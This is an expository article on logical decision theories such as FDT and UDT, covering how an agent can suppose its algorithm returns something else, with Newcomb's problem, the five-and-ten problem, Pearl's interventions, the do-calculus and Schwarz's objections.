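# Representing Counterfactual and Causal Dependence in Logical Decision Theories

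## The problem: supposing that an algorithm returns something else

According to logical decision theories, an agent should choose as if it were fixing the output of its decision algorithm. More familiar theories have the agent choose among physical acts. The two approaches can lead to different choices when something else runs the same algorithm or a good model of it, such as a copy of the agent or a predictor with access to its source code. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) sets out one version, known as FDT. Another, updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, has the agent pick a policy, a rule from observations to acts, before it takes any observation into account.

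To compare options, an agent in any version of logical decision theory has to ask what would follow if its algorithm returned something it does not return. But a deterministic algorithm's output on a given input is a mathematical fact. Yudkowsky and Soares compare supposing a different output to supposing that 6288 + 1048 does not equal 7336, and they consider the lack of a satisfactory account of such suppositions the main drawback of FDT relative to causal decision theory. Proposed accounts draw on causal modelling, logic and the theory of programming languages.

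### Newcomb's problem and three ways to evaluate an act

Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969. An agent faces two boxes. The transparent one holds $1,000. The opaque one holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if she expected one-boxing, left it empty if she expected two-boxing, and gone away. Usually the predictor is merely reliable, and Yudkowsky and Soares make her right 99% of the time. Things are cleaner if the agent is deterministic and the predictor simply runs the agent's algorithm. With A() for the algorithm, the whole situation is then a short program that returns the agent's winnings:

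```
def newcomb():
    opaque = 1000000 if A() == "one" else 0   # the predictor's run
    if A() == "one":                          # the agent's run
        return opaque
    return opaque + 1000
```

Decision theorists agree that an agent should total, for each act, the utility of each outcome multiplied by its probability on the supposition of that act, and then choose the act with the highest total. Their dispute is over what "on the supposition of" means. Since A() occurs twice, they disagree about which occurrences the agent may imagine changing.

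An evidential decision theorist reads it as ordinary conditional probability. She asks how good the news would be if she learned that she had done it. With the 99% predictor, the expected value of one-boxing is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and that of two-boxing is 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. With the predictor who runs the algorithm, the values are $1,000,000 and $1,000. She therefore takes one box in both cases. But the calculation works only if both acts have nonzero probability. If she is certain that she will one-box, probabilities conditional on two-boxing are undefined, and Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an agent with such extreme priors can end up doing anything, whatever she knows about the world.

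A causal decision theorist imagines changing only her physical act and its effects. The predictor has already acted, so the contents of the opaque box stay the same. In the program, this means replacing the second A() with a constant and leaving the first unchanged. Let p be her probability that the box is full. One-boxing is worth $1,000,000p and two-boxing is worth $1,000,000p + $1,000, so two-boxing is better by $1,000 for every value of p. The predictor follows the same reasoning, foresees that she will two-box, and leaves the box empty, so she gets $1,000. Defenders of causal decision theory accept this result but reply that the problem rewards irrational people. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the predictor responds only to the act it expects, not to how the agent chooses it, so anyone who predictably takes one box gets the million.

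A logical decision theorist imagines the algorithm's output changing, along with everything that depends on it, so she replaces both occurrences of A() with the same constant. One-boxing then yields $1,000,000 and two-boxing yields $1,000, so she takes one box. The causal reasoner is tempted by the combination of a full box and two-boxing, but no single output of A() produces it. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Computer Scientists*, an online explainer, presents the supposition as a general operator, the probability of an outcome given the logical fact that the algorithm outputs a certain policy. According to the article, nobody has fully specified this operator. Substituting a constant worked above only because the program writes both calls the same way. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) ask how an agent can recognise its own algorithm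 when it is obfuscated or written in a different programming language.

### The five-and-ten problem

Newcomb's problem has a predictor in it, and one might suspect her of causing the trouble. The five-and-ten problem does without her. An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money:

```
def five_and_ten():
    return 10 if A() == "ten" else 5
```

The agent is a deterministic program that knows both this code and its own. (A program can contain a description of its own source code, by a standard trick called quining.) *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) surveys the obstacles facing agents that are part of the world they act on. It uses this problem to show how hard it is to say formally that taking the ten is better.

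Suppose A() returns "ten". Peano arithmetic, the standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, can verify any finite run step by step. Since this run is finite, the axioms prove that A() = "ten", and hence that A() ≠ "five". An agent that asks "what if I took the five?" is supposing something that its own axioms refute.

In classical logic such a supposition is useless, because the conditional P → Q is true whenever P is false. A system that has proved not-P can also prove P → Q for any Q. Assuming P gives "P or Q", and since not-P rules out P, Q follows. The agent's axioms therefore prove both that if it takes the five it gets $5 and that if it takes the five it gets $1,000,000. Nelson Goodman made the general point in the 1950s, as the blog post *Decision theory* recounts. His example was a piece of butter that nobody ever heated. Read truth-functionally, it is true that if somebody had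 heated the butter it would have melted, and also true that it would not have. The butter could at least have been heated, but no change of circumstances makes this program return "five" on this input.

*The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism* (Fallenstein, 2013) traces the problem to the need to compare acts. An agent that acts once it has proved "if I do this, the goal is achieved" relies only on a conditional whose antecedent turns out true. An agent that maximises must also rank that act against the others, using conditionals whose antecedents are false. If the agent takes the $5, then "if I take the $10, I get $1" is vacuously true, and the agent may have taken the $5 because it proved that conditional. An agent that settles for any act yielding at least $7 avoids the problem. The problem returns if the agent has a default act and switches only when it can prove that another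 act does better, because it must again assign a value to an act it will not take.

The problem takes a different form when an agent uses probabilities instead of proofs. A standard Bayesian agent gives probability 1 to every logical truth, so one that knows its own code gives probability 0 to the act it will not take, and any probability conditional on that act is 0/0. Uncertainty about its hardware, which any real machine has, would make these probabilities well defined, but the agent could still reason badly with them. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It reasons that, given that it goes right, it is broken and bad things follow, so it goes left.

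Forcing the agent to try each act at random now and then gives it real data, but the data may show what happens when it acts at random rather than when it chooses the act. Demski and Garrabrant imagine such an agent applying for a job as a security guard, with an interviewer who can read its source code. A single random theft might go unpunished because nobody could have predicted it, but the agent would not get the job if stealing were its settled behaviour.

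The agent could instead ask what would happen if it used a different algorithm. This involves no contradiction, since many programs do return "five". Yudkowsky and Soares consider this variant and reject it because of Newcomb's problem, where the predictor runs the agent's actual algorithm. Her prediction doesn't change when the agent imagines using a different one, unless the agent also imagines that everybody who runs the old algorithm gets the new one's output. That is the same as the original supposition that the old algorithm returns something else.

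They are nevertheless fairly relaxed about the difficulty, which they call technical rather than philosophical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably contradictory. The comparison seems only partly apt. Nobody has proved the conjecture, so a mathematician who supposes it false has no proof to the contrary, whereas the five-and-ten agent may already have proved that its own supposition is false.

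### Structural models, interventions and impossible antecedents

Causal modelling has a tidy answer to a neighbouring question, and it is the obvious thing to borrow. A structural causal model is a set of equations, one per variable, each giving that variable's value from its direct causes and background inputs. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, works with the case of smoking and cancer. Let G record whether a person has a certain genetic lesion, S whether she smokes, and Y whether she gets cancer:

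```
G := f_G(e_G)
S := f_S(G, e_S)
Y := f_Y(G, S, e_Y)
```

The e terms stand for everything the model leaves unexplained, and the sign := means that the causes are on the right and the effect is on the left. An intervention, written do(S = s), deletes the equation for S and replaces S with the constant s in the other equations. The modeller then solves the remaining equations. G keeps its value, but Y may change. If the intervention sets S to the value it already had, nothing else changes. Sjölander calls this rule consistency.

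Interventions work even when a causal model is deterministic. *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025) reports that Judea Pearl, who developed the framework, restricts it to causally deterministic domains, partly because he thinks that counterfactuals need determinism. Once the e terms have definite values, a non-smoker is as certain not to smoke as the five-and-ten agent is to take the ten. But the non-smoker's certainty rests on the equation for S, and the intervention removes that equation before adding S = 1, so the result is consistent. With a program, the corresponding certainty rests on the program's text and on arithmetic. To suppose A() = "five" without contradiction, one has to give up part of the text or the arithmetic, and nothing in arithmetic identifies which part is the equation to delete.

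A logical counterfactual is a claim about what would hold if some logical or mathematical fact, such as a program's output, were different. Philosophers call a counterfactual with an impossible antecedent a counterpossible, and an agent needs one when it considers an act it will not take. When it considers the act it will take, the supposition is true, so the counterfactual should give what actually happens. Arbital lists this as a desirable property of any account, and it is the consistency rule applied to logical counterfactuals.

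### Implication, correlation and intervention

People use "Y depends on X" for at least three relations. Logical implication holds when the premises, together with X = x, entail Y = y. Statistical dependence holds when learning X changes the probability of Y. Dependence under intervention holds when do(X = x) gives different results for Y as x varies. Arbital's *Causal decision theories* illustrates the difference between correlation and intervention with two sentences. "If Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, somebody else did" is a sound inference from the news that Kennedy is dead, whereas "If Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy, somebody else would have" means that a second gunman was standing by.

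A toy model, not taken from any published source, distinguishes all three. It reduces the smoking model to G := e, S := G, Y := G, so the lesion alone determines both smoking and cancer. The model has two versions, one with e as a fair coin flip and one with e fixed at 0.

| Question about smoking (S = 1) | e is a fair coin | e = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Do the equations entail S = 1 → Y = 1? | Yes | Yes, and S = 1 → Y = 0 as well |
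| Probability of Y = 1 given S = 1 | 1 | 0/0, undefined |
| Probability of Y = 1 under do(S = 1) | 1/2 | 0 |

With the coin, implication and conditional probability agree, and anyone who relied on either would give up smoking to avoid a cancer that smoking does not cause. This is a simplified form of the smoking lesion problem, the usual objection to evidential decision theory. With e = 0, the equations determine that the person does not smoke, so she is in the same position as the five-and-ten agent. Implication then supports every conclusion about what would happen if she smoked, and the conditional probability is undefined, so only the intervention gives her a usable answer.

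Logical decision theorists want a notion of dependence under intervention in which an algorithm's output is what varies. Yudkowsky and Soares call this subjunctive dependence. If two working calculators, one in Paris and one in Tokyo, both add 6288 and 1048, their answers depend on the same sum, though neither calculator affects the other. Suppose both calculators also happen to be pink. Their colours match as perfectly as their answers do, but if somebody had bought a green one in Paris, the one in Tokyo would still be pink. An FDT agent takes one box because the prediction depends on the output of the agent's algorithm, much as both answers depend on the same sum. It also smokes, because the lesion doesn't depend on that output, just as the colour of one calculator doesn't depend on the colour of the other. A perfect match doesn't by itself show which kind of case one is in, so subjunctive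 dependence is hard to recover from observation.

### Expressing one formalism inside another

Interventions give an answer in cases where implication doesn't, so one could try to express the causal calculus in the logic the agent already uses. Whether this helps depends on what we mean by expressing it in that logic.

Logicians define a translation from one logic to another as a map from formulas to formulas such that whenever premises Γ yield φ in the first logic, the translated premises yield the translated φ in the second. The translation is conservative if the converse also holds, so that inferences invalid in the first logic remain invalid when translated. *From inconsistency to incompatibility* (2022) gives this definition, while *From translations to non-collapsing logic combinations* (2025) also requires maps that relate the models of the two logics. A classic example translates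 intuitionistic logic, which does not assume that every statement is either true or false, into S4, a classical logic with an added operator for necessity.

Jeřábek (2011), in *The ubiquity of conservative translations*, proved that every logic with countably many formulas in which each conclusion needs only finitely many premises has a conservative translation into classical propositional logic. Most of the non-classical logics in the literature can also serve as the target. So the mere existence of a conservative translation shows very little about whether two formalisms treat a supposition alike.

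For causal counterfactuals, a programmer can write a routine that takes a list of equations, deletes one, inserts a constant and solves the rest, and Peano arithmetic can prove what the routine returns. The theorem is true of the edited list, but it does not help work out what the unedited program would return on the supposition that A() = "five". Someone also still has to supply the list and specify which equation to delete.

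An encoding can therefore be perfectly faithful and still not help the agent work out what would happen if its algorithm returned something else. Four questions, which don't come from any single author, help to judge whether a proposal does better.

1. Does the translation preserve the rules of the source formalism?
2. Is there a definite, non-trivial answer when the agent provably does not take the act?
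3. Does supposing an act change everything that depends on the same algorithm?
4. Who supplies the structure, the theory or the modeller?

For causal models, preserving the rules means at least preserving consistency. "Definite" excludes 0/0, and "non-trivial" excludes a logic in which every answer is a theorem. These requirements are independent of the one about shared algorithms. Pearl's interventions on the physical act follow their own rules and give a definite answer in the five-and-ten problem, but they do not change the predictor's run in Newcomb's problem. With plain implication, if arithmetic proves that the predictor's program always agrees with A(), then supposing an output for A() implies the same output for her program, however she wrote it, but supposing a false output also implies every absurdity.

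Algorithms can also be more or less similar. Soares and Fallenstein describe an opponent who does what the agent does 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise, and others who work from an imperfect model of the agent. Finding exact copies would not be enough in these cases.

*Decision theory* shows how much an agent's choice depends on the structure the modeller supplies. It treats Newcomb's problem with three choices of the variable to set. If the variable is the agent's action, the agent takes both boxes. If it is the agent's physical circuitry, which the predictor scanned, the agent takes one. If it is the output of the agent's algorithm, the agent also takes one, but it will now cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma (a game in which each player gains by defecting, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection) with a distant player who runs the same algorithm and whom its circuitry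 cannot affect. Pearl's rules are the same in all three cases, so the advice differs because the modeller chose a different variable.

Yudkowsky and Soares openly say that FDT, as they define it, takes the graph of dependencies as an input. Demski and Garrabrant think the habit of taking such structure as given is more basic than any one theory. Someone who states a decision problem and then tries out different agents in it has already divided the world into an agent and an environment with a place for the agent. They say that making this division is most of the work of solving the problem.

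## Pearl's causal models with a node for the decision algorithm

Ideally, Yudkowsky and Soares would like an operator that takes any logical sentence and updates an agent's beliefs to a scenario in which the sentence is true. They don't know how to define one, so they settle for something more modest. They give the agent a graph that records how changing one variable changes the others, where a variable may stand for a mathematical fact as well as a physical one. The agent then applies Pearl's do() to the variable for the output of its own decision function. Next to the rule for causal decision theory (CDT), theirs looks like this:

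```
CDT(P, G, x) = the act a that maximises E(V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x)
FDT(P, G, x) = the act a that maximises E(V | do(F_x = a))
```

P is the agent's probability distribution, G is the graph, x is what the agent has observed, and V is the utility of the outcome. CDT sets the physical act and conditions on the observation. FDT sets F_x, the variable for the decision function's output on input x, and uses the observation only to choose which variable to set. The function takes the whole model as an input, so the model must contain a variable whose name refers to the model itself. This is harmless because the agent needs only the variable's name, not its value.

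### Newcomb's problem and its relatives on the graph

In Newcomb's problem the agent's body carries out what F returns, and the predictor works F out with occasional errors. The graph therefore has one arrow from F to the act and another from F to the prediction. As equations, with ACC for whether the predictor gets it right:

```
ACC  := "right" with probability 0.99, otherwise "wrong"
ACT  := F
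PRED := F if ACC = "right", otherwise the other option
BOX  := 1000000 if PRED = "one", otherwise 0
V    := BOX if ACT = "one", otherwise BOX + 1000
```

Setting F to "one" changes ACT and PRED together, so V averages $990,000. Setting F to "two" gives an average of $11,000, so the FDT agent takes one box.

A causal decision theorist can use the same equations but changes the one for ACT. This leaves BOX unchanged, so she takes both boxes for the extra $1,000.

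An evidential decision theorist gets the same two figures as the FDT agent in Newcomb's problem, so that problem doesn't separate them, but the smoking lesion problem does. Yudkowsky and Soares credit Allan Gibbard and William Harper with noticing that one probability distribution serves for both problems. We can rename two-boxing as smoking, the two-boxing disposition as the lesion and the empty box as death without changing any of the numbers. An evidential agent therefore has to treat the two problems alike, and so does a causal agent, because her graph also stays the same. The FDT agent needs a new graph, with an arrow from F to smoking but none from F to cancer, and this change in the arrows is the only reason she takes one box in Newcomb's problem but smokes in the smoking lesion problem.

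Yudkowsky and Soares consider the smoking lesion problem badly confused, since the agent has to be unsure of her own desires, and they prefer a case called XOR blackmail. An agent hears a rumour that termites have done $1,000,000 of damage to her house. An honest predictor finds out the truth and sends a letter asking for $1,000 if and only if either the house is clean and she will pay, or it has termites and she will refuse. Once she has the letter, paying would mean the house is clean and refusing would mean it has termites, so an evidential agent pays. On the FDT graph, the letter is downstream of F but the termites are not. Let t be the probability of termites. If F returns "pay", the letter comes only when the house is clean, and she loses $1,000,000t + $1,000(1 − t) on average. If F returns "refuse", she loses only $1,000,000t on average, so an FDT agent refuses.

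*Operationalizing FDT*, a forum post, gives an example in which the number of arrows matters. Someone simulates a deterministic agent three times in identical circumstances. Each copy can press a button at a cost of $1, and the agent gets $1,000 if at least two copies press. With an arrow from F to each press, do(F = "press") yields $997 and not pressing yields nothing. A causal reasoner imagines changing one press while the other two stay fixed. Her press would help only if exactly one of the other two copies pressed. Identical copies always act alike, so she doesn't press.

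The five-and-ten problem is trivial on this graph. F determines the act and the act determines the money, so do(F = "five") gives $5 and do(F = "ten") gives $10, even for an agent that has proved that F = "ten". The modeller can add a variable CODE for the program's text and an equation that sets F to the result of running it. The intervention deletes that equation, so the text no longer determines what the program returns. By making F a variable with its own equation, the modeller has specified which step to give up, which arithmetic alone did not do.

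### The axioms of intervention

Whether do(F = "two") counts as an intervention depends on the rules it obeys. David Galles and Judea Pearl give three such rules in *An axiomatic characterization of causal counterfactuals* (1998). In what follows, Y_x is the value Y takes when one sets X to x, and Y_{x,w} is its value when one also sets W to w.

- Effectiveness: X_x = x. A variable takes the value one sets it to.
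- Composition: if W_x = w, then Y_{x,w} = Y_x. Setting W to the value it would have had anyway changes nothing else.
- Reversibility: if Y_{x,w} = y and W_{x,y} = w, then Y_x = y, where Y and W are different variables.

With no X set beforehand, composition is the consistency rule from causal modelling.

The notation assumes that Y_x has exactly one value. Joseph Halpern made this assumption explicit in *Axiomatizing Causal Reasoning*, where the requirement that the equations have unique solutions is a separate axiom. The assumption can fail when variables influence each other in a loop, which happens easily in decision problems with predictors. In a version of Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor and two transparent boxes, the agent sees whether the million is there. If she takes one box when she sees the million and both when she doesn't, a model with just one variable for her act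 and one for the box has two solutions, because each variable depends on the other. Either the box is full and she takes one box, or it is empty and she takes both. For an agent who does the reverse, the equations have no solution. Reversibility fails along with uniqueness. For the first agent, setting the box to full makes her take one box, and setting her act to one-boxing fills the box, so reversibility implies that the box is full when nobody intervenes. The same argument with an empty box and two-boxing implies that it is empty.

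Yudkowsky and Soares avoid the loop by giving the function a separate variable for each input. F_full is its output when the agent sees a million, and F_empty is its output when she sees nothing. The prediction depends on F_full, the box depends on the prediction, and the box determines which variable sets her act, so influence runs one way. With the 99% predictor, and q for the probability that she takes both boxes when the million is missing, setting F_full to "one" yields an expected $990,000 + $10q and setting it to "two" yields $10,010 + $990q. The first is larger for every q, so she leaves the $1,000 behind even when she can see the million.

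In any graph without loops, one can order the variables so that each comes after everything that influences it, then compute their values in that order, which gives exactly one solution. Replacing an equation with a constant only removes arrows, so there is still exactly one solution after an intervention. Effectiveness holds because the constant is the new equation. Composition holds because, if W was going to equal w anyway, the old solution also solves the equations with W fixed at w, and no other solution exists. For reversibility, at least one of Y and W is not downstream of the other. If W is not downstream of Y, setting Y did not change W, so W_x = w, and composition gives Y_x = Y_{x,w} = y. If Y is not downstream of W, setting W did not change Y, so Y_x = y. *On Open-Universe Causal Reasoning* (2019) also treats reversibility as derivable from the other axioms in this setting.

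Pearl's rules therefore hold in any FDT graph without loops, whatever its variables stand for, because the argument doesn't rely on time or physics. For the same reason, satisfying the axioms doesn't show that a graph's arrows are right. The axioms would also hold in a graph with a wrong arrow, such as one from the sum of 6288 and 1048 to the colour of a calculator in Tokyo.

Galles and Pearl point out that effectiveness and composition also hold on David Lewis's account of counterfactuals, which checks whether the consequent is true in the closest possible worlds where the antecedent is true. Reversibility doesn't hold on his account in general, but that makes no difference in graphs without loops. *From Causal Models To Counterfactual Structures* (2011) explains that Halpern's own complete list for such graphs needs a further axiom that excludes loops. So the logic of an FDT graph is close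 to Lewis's. But if the function returns "one", there is no possible world in which it returns "two", so an FDT agent can't use Lewis's method of assigning truth values.

### The do-calculus and probabilities for logical facts

So far the modeller has supplied the equations, but a statistician usually has only a graph and some data. How much can be inferred from these depends on the question. Ibeling and Icard (2020), in *Probabilistic Reasoning across the Causal Hierarchy*, turn Pearl's three levels of causal question into three formal languages. The lowest expresses ordinary probabilities. The middle one adds the probability that Y = y if one sets X = x. The highest allows combinations of such conditionals, including ones about different interventions. They give axioms for each language and prove that the axioms are complete for structural causal models.

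Each language can distinguish models that the one below cannot. Ibeling and Icard first compare a model in which a coin flip sets X and X sets Y with a model in which the flip sets Y and Y sets X. X and Y always match in both, so all the probabilities agree, but setting X to 1 guarantees Y = 1 only in the first model. Their second pair of models can be retold as a medical trial. In the first model, a third of patients recover only if treated, and two thirds recover only if untreated. In the second, a third recover regardless, a third recover only if untreated, and a third never recover. In both models, a third of treated patients and two thirds of untreated ones recover, so no experiment on separate groups can distinguish them. Yet the probability that a patient would recover if treated but not if untreated is 1/3 in the first model and 0 in the second.

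The FDT rule belongs to the middle level, since it asks only for E(V | do(F_x = a)). Pearl's do-calculus is a set of three rules for reducing such questions to the lowest level, where data can answer them. The rules depend on whether the graph separates two sets of variables, meaning that every path between them is blocked. A variable with a known value blocks a path through it unless two arrows of the path meet there. Where two arrows do meet, the variable blocks the path as long as neither it nor anything downstream of it has a known value. The rules are:

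1. One may drop an observation: P(y | do(x), z, w) = P(y | do(x), w), if X and W separate Y from Z in the graph without the arrows into X.
2. One may exchange an intervention for an observation: P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), z, w), if X and W separate Y from Z in the graph without the arrows into X and out of Z.
3. One may drop an intervention: P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), w), if X and W separate Y from Z in the graph without the arrows into X and without the arrows into those members of Z that are not upstream of W.

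In the Newcomb graph, removing the arrows out of F leaves no path between F and BOX, so the exchange rule gives P(full | do(F = "two")) = P(full | F = "two"). That rule doesn't apply to ACT, because F still connects ACT to BOX after the arrows out of ACT are removed. Removing the arrow into ACT instead leaves only the path through V, where two arrows meet, so the rule for dropping an intervention gives P(full | do(ACT = "two")) = P(full). The calculus therefore reproduces both theories' answers.

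The two results differ in that P(full) is well defined for any agent, while P(full | F = "two") is 0/0 for an agent that has proved F = "one". Evidential decision theory had the same problem. The equations avoided it because they specified what the predictor does for each value of F. An agent with only a graph and a probability distribution needs a distribution that leaves the agent's output uncertain and whose independences match the graph.

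Such a distribution could come from the agent's uncertainty about calculations it hasn't finished. Soares and Fallenstein wrote in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (2015) that there was not yet a satisfactory theory of this kind of uncertainty. A later candidate is a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and revises them as it finds more proofs. Early in its run, it would give F = "two" a probability above 0. Its probabilities may or may not also show the independences in the graph, and *Operationalizing FDT* leaves this to be checked case by case.

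In *Counterfactual spaces*, Park, Yang and Icard (2026) treat interventions and counterfactuals as orthogonal concepts, not as steps on Pearl's ladder. They build counterfactuals from a joint probability space over several worlds rather than from interventions. An FDT agent using this approach would no longer need arrows to state a counterfactual, but someone would still have to supply the joint probabilities of a world where F returns "one" and a world where it returns "two".

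### Four versions of the logical do-operator

In ordinary causal decision theory, an agent never observes the effects of an act before choosing it. An FDT agent can, as in the transparent boxes problem and Parfit's hitchhiker. In the latter, an agent is dying in the desert, and a driver who is very good at predicting people will take her to town only if he expects her to pay him once they arrive. She is now in town and must decide whether to pay. *Operationalizing FDT* values the rescue at 1,000 and the payment at 1. She already knows that she is in town, even though this fact is downstream of F.

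The post's author observes that the operator now requires two choices that make no difference in ordinary causal problems. When the agent supposes a value for F, she may cut the arrows into F or leave them, and she may keep what she knows about variables downstream of F or forget it. This gives four operators. If she keeps the knowledge that she is in town, paying is worth 999 and not paying is worth 1,000, so she doesn't pay. If she forgets it, not paying means that the driver probably leaves her in the desert, so she pays. Cutting the arrows makes no difference here, because nothing upstream of F matters.

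It does matter in a logical version of XOR blackmail. Early in life, before thinking about any of this, an agent finds a proof that she will either die soon or burn $10, but not both. Burning the money has no logical influence on whether she dies. According to the post, an agent who forgets burns the money unless she also cuts.

These verdicts depend on where the proof goes in the graph, which the post doesn't specify. There are two natural ways to draw it. An earlier logical fact might determine both the burning and the dying, with an arrow to each. Or the statement "exactly one of these will happen" might be a variable with arrows into it from both, like the letter in the termite case. The table shows the results of all four operators on both graphs. Only the hitchhiker column and two entries in the common-source column come from the post.

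| Operator | Hitchhiker, already in town | $10 case, common source | $10 case, common effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut arrows into F, keep observations | Doesn't pay | Keeps the $10 | Burns it |
| Cut arrows into F, forget what is downstream | Pays | Keeps the $10 | Keeps the $10 |
| Leave arrows, keep observations (evidential decision theory) | Doesn't pay | Burns it | Burns it |
| Leave arrows, forget what is downstream | Pays | Burns it | Keeps the $10 |

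The post's verdicts fit the diagram with a common source. With the other diagram, both forgetful operators discard the proof and the agent keeps her money. The author doubts that the situation could arise, since an agent who never updates on observations would be unlikely to deduce such a statement unless burning the money really influenced dying. The author is undecided between the two forgetful operators, but uses the one that cuts for the final proposal. That operator is also the closest to Yudkowsky and Soares's rule, which doesn't condition on the observation.

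Pearl's own method for answering a counterfactual question after an observation, which isn't among the four, uses the observation to update beliefs about background variables, then makes the intervention and recomputes everything downstream. A hitchhiker who is sure that she is the paying kind infers from being in town that the driver read her correctly. Had she been the refusing kind, he would have left her behind, so she pays. A hitchhiker who is sure that she is the refusing kind infers that the driver read her wrongly. Had she been the paying kind, he would have got that wrong too and left her behind, so she refuses. The method is a poor guide to what to do because each hitchhiker only confirms what she already believed about herself.

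Setting a variable that many copies share can also make an agent count those copies twice. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, experimenters wake a person once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails. Suppose she considers tails twice as likely because it leads to twice as many awakenings. If she also treats the results of all her copies' bets as results of her own decision, tails counts double again and she accepts odds of 4 to 1. *Operationalizing FDT* reports this double-counting for evidential decision theory and expects FDT to have it by default. To avoid it, the paper has the agent never update on observations, which its author finds unfortunate.

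### Where the graph could come from

Soares and Fallenstein tried the graphical approach for updateless decision theory before the FDT paper came out. Their example is a prisoner's dilemma between two copies of an agent. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other player gets 0. Their graph has a node for the algorithm A() with an arrow to each player's act. Changing that node changes both acts, so the agent gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, and it cooperates.

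Soares and Fallenstein identify two obstacles. The first is constructing the graph from a description of the world. Causal decision theory has a version of this problem, since an accurate description contains transistors or neurons and no single node called "the agent's act". But a logical graph also requires separating algorithms from the physical processes that run them, which brings back the problem of recognising the same algorithm in different code. (Even for circuits, it is hard to say what makes a device compute a given function.) The second obstacle is working out how a change to one algorithm's node affects the nodes of other algorithms. An algorithm that calls A() clearly changes, but the effect is less clear for one that merely correlates with A() without referring to it, or one that belongs to somebody with a rough model of the agent. Soares and Fallenstein add that a general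 method for propagating such changes would make the graph unnecessary. The environment is itself an algorithm, so one could ask directly what it returns supposing that A() returns a certain act, an idea that led them from graphs to proof search.

Pearl explains how to infer a graph of physical causes from observation and experiment. Yudkowsky and Soares know of no comparable method for logical dependence, and they call finding one perhaps the largest open problem for FDT. They are not sure it can be done within Pearl's framework. *Operationalizing FDT* offers three ideas. All three start from the fact that a causal graph implies which variables are independent given the values of others, so one can test a proposed graph by checking whether those independences hold.

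One idea is to infer the graph from the agent's joint distribution over logical facts. This fails if the agent already knows the facts, because a fact with probability 1 is independent of every other fact. The agent would then have to forget them, perhaps by going back to an earlier state or erasing some arguments, but the author has no specific method for this. A second idea is to use a logical inductor, whose earlier stages are states of ignorance the agent could go back to. Neither idea includes a rule for choosing the earlier state, and different states might imply different graphs.

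The third idea applies even to facts we already know. It borrows from algorithmic information theory, which measures the information two strings share by comparing the shortest program that produces both with the combined length of the shortest programs for each. The post applies this to proofs, so two facts are dependent if the shortest proof of both is shorter than their separate shortest proofs combined. Since people become confident of many mathematical claims without a proof, the author would like to extend the measure to heuristic arguments.

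The Newcomb program from the previous section, where the predictor runs A(), is a good test of the measure. A proof that A() returns "one" follows the run of A() step by step. A proof that the predictor's program returns "one" follows the same run and adds a line. One run is enough to prove both, so the measure correctly indicates a strong dependence, and would do so even if both facts were already known.

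The saving doesn't give the direction of the arrow, though, because it is the same whichever fact comes first. Adding a third fact, F, doesn't settle the direction either. Once F's value is available as a premise, the remaining proofs about ACT and PRED are short and have nothing in common, so ACT and PRED are independent given F. That fits a graph in which F influences both, but it also fits a chain in which PRED influences F and F influences ACT. Both graphs agree with all the shared proof structure, yet they recommend different acts. The intervention do(F = "two") changes the prediction in the first graph but not in the chain, so on the chain the agent takes both boxes.

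The author knows that several graphs can share the same independences, but hopes that real graphs are rich enough to include a further variable that settles which one is correct. Such a variable sometimes exists. With the 99% predictor, learning whether the predictor erred gives the agent no information about F, but does give information about PRED (unless the agent considers both outputs of F equally likely). The arrows from F and from the error must therefore both lead into PRED, which places F upstream. A predictor who runs A() exactly never errs, so this variable is unavailable when the dependence is strongest.

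A commenter on the post raises a different problem. Probabilities allow negative dependence, where one fact makes another less likely, but proof lengths don't. Joining separate proofs of two facts proves both, so the shortest joint proof can't be longer than the two together, apart from a few symbols. This matters in a prisoner's dilemma against an opponent who always does the opposite of what A() returns. The proof of what he does also contains the run of A(), followed by one extra step, so the measure scores him about as high as a copy. With Soares and Fallenstein's payoffs, the agent should cooperate with the copy (for a payoff of 2 instead of 1) and defect against this opponent (for 3 instead of 0). Using the measure only to draw the graph's arrows and leaving the rest to the agent's probabilities would lose the measure's attraction, which was that it works for an agent whose probabilities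 are already all 0 or 1.

The author's best guess at a full procedure is therefore to write down an intuitive graph, check it against the independences, and revise it until they match. The author says a proper formalisation would not need the intuitive first step.

### Schwarz's objections and the replies

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz published the criticisms he had made when he refereed the FDT paper for a philosophy journal. He had recommended major revisions, and the editors rejected the paper. Some of his criticisms concern FDT's advice, which he finds insane in cases of blackmail. He also objects that Yudkowsky and Soares say so little about how to suppose something mathematically impossible.

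Schwarz notes that mathematicians who prove a claim by contradiction accept everything that follows from the impossible supposition. If FDT agents did the same, they would face the five-and-ten agent's difficulty again, and two-boxing would imply even that the box held a round square. An intervention on a graph avoids this problem because it deletes the equation for F and changes only what is downstream of F. Modelers draw no arrow from F to round squares, so the intervention doesn't imply that the box holds one.

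Schwarz's next point is harder to answer. Someone who supposes that FDT returns "two" presumably remains certain of the axioms of arithmetic, which entail that it returns "one". But a classical probability function can't give probability 1 to the axioms and less than 1 to something they entail. This causes no trouble on a small graph, because the variables are just labels with values, and the probabilities over them are still coherent after the intervention. The incoherence appears when the agent's beliefs also cover the sentences that connect the axioms to F. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT is covered by a theorem of James Joyce's, which derives expected utility maximisation from conditions on preferences and beliefs. According to Schwarz, the theorem assumes that an agent's probabilities remain coherent when the agent supposes something. So the theorem can apply to FDT only if the agent's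 model leaves out most of the mathematics that makes the supposition impossible.

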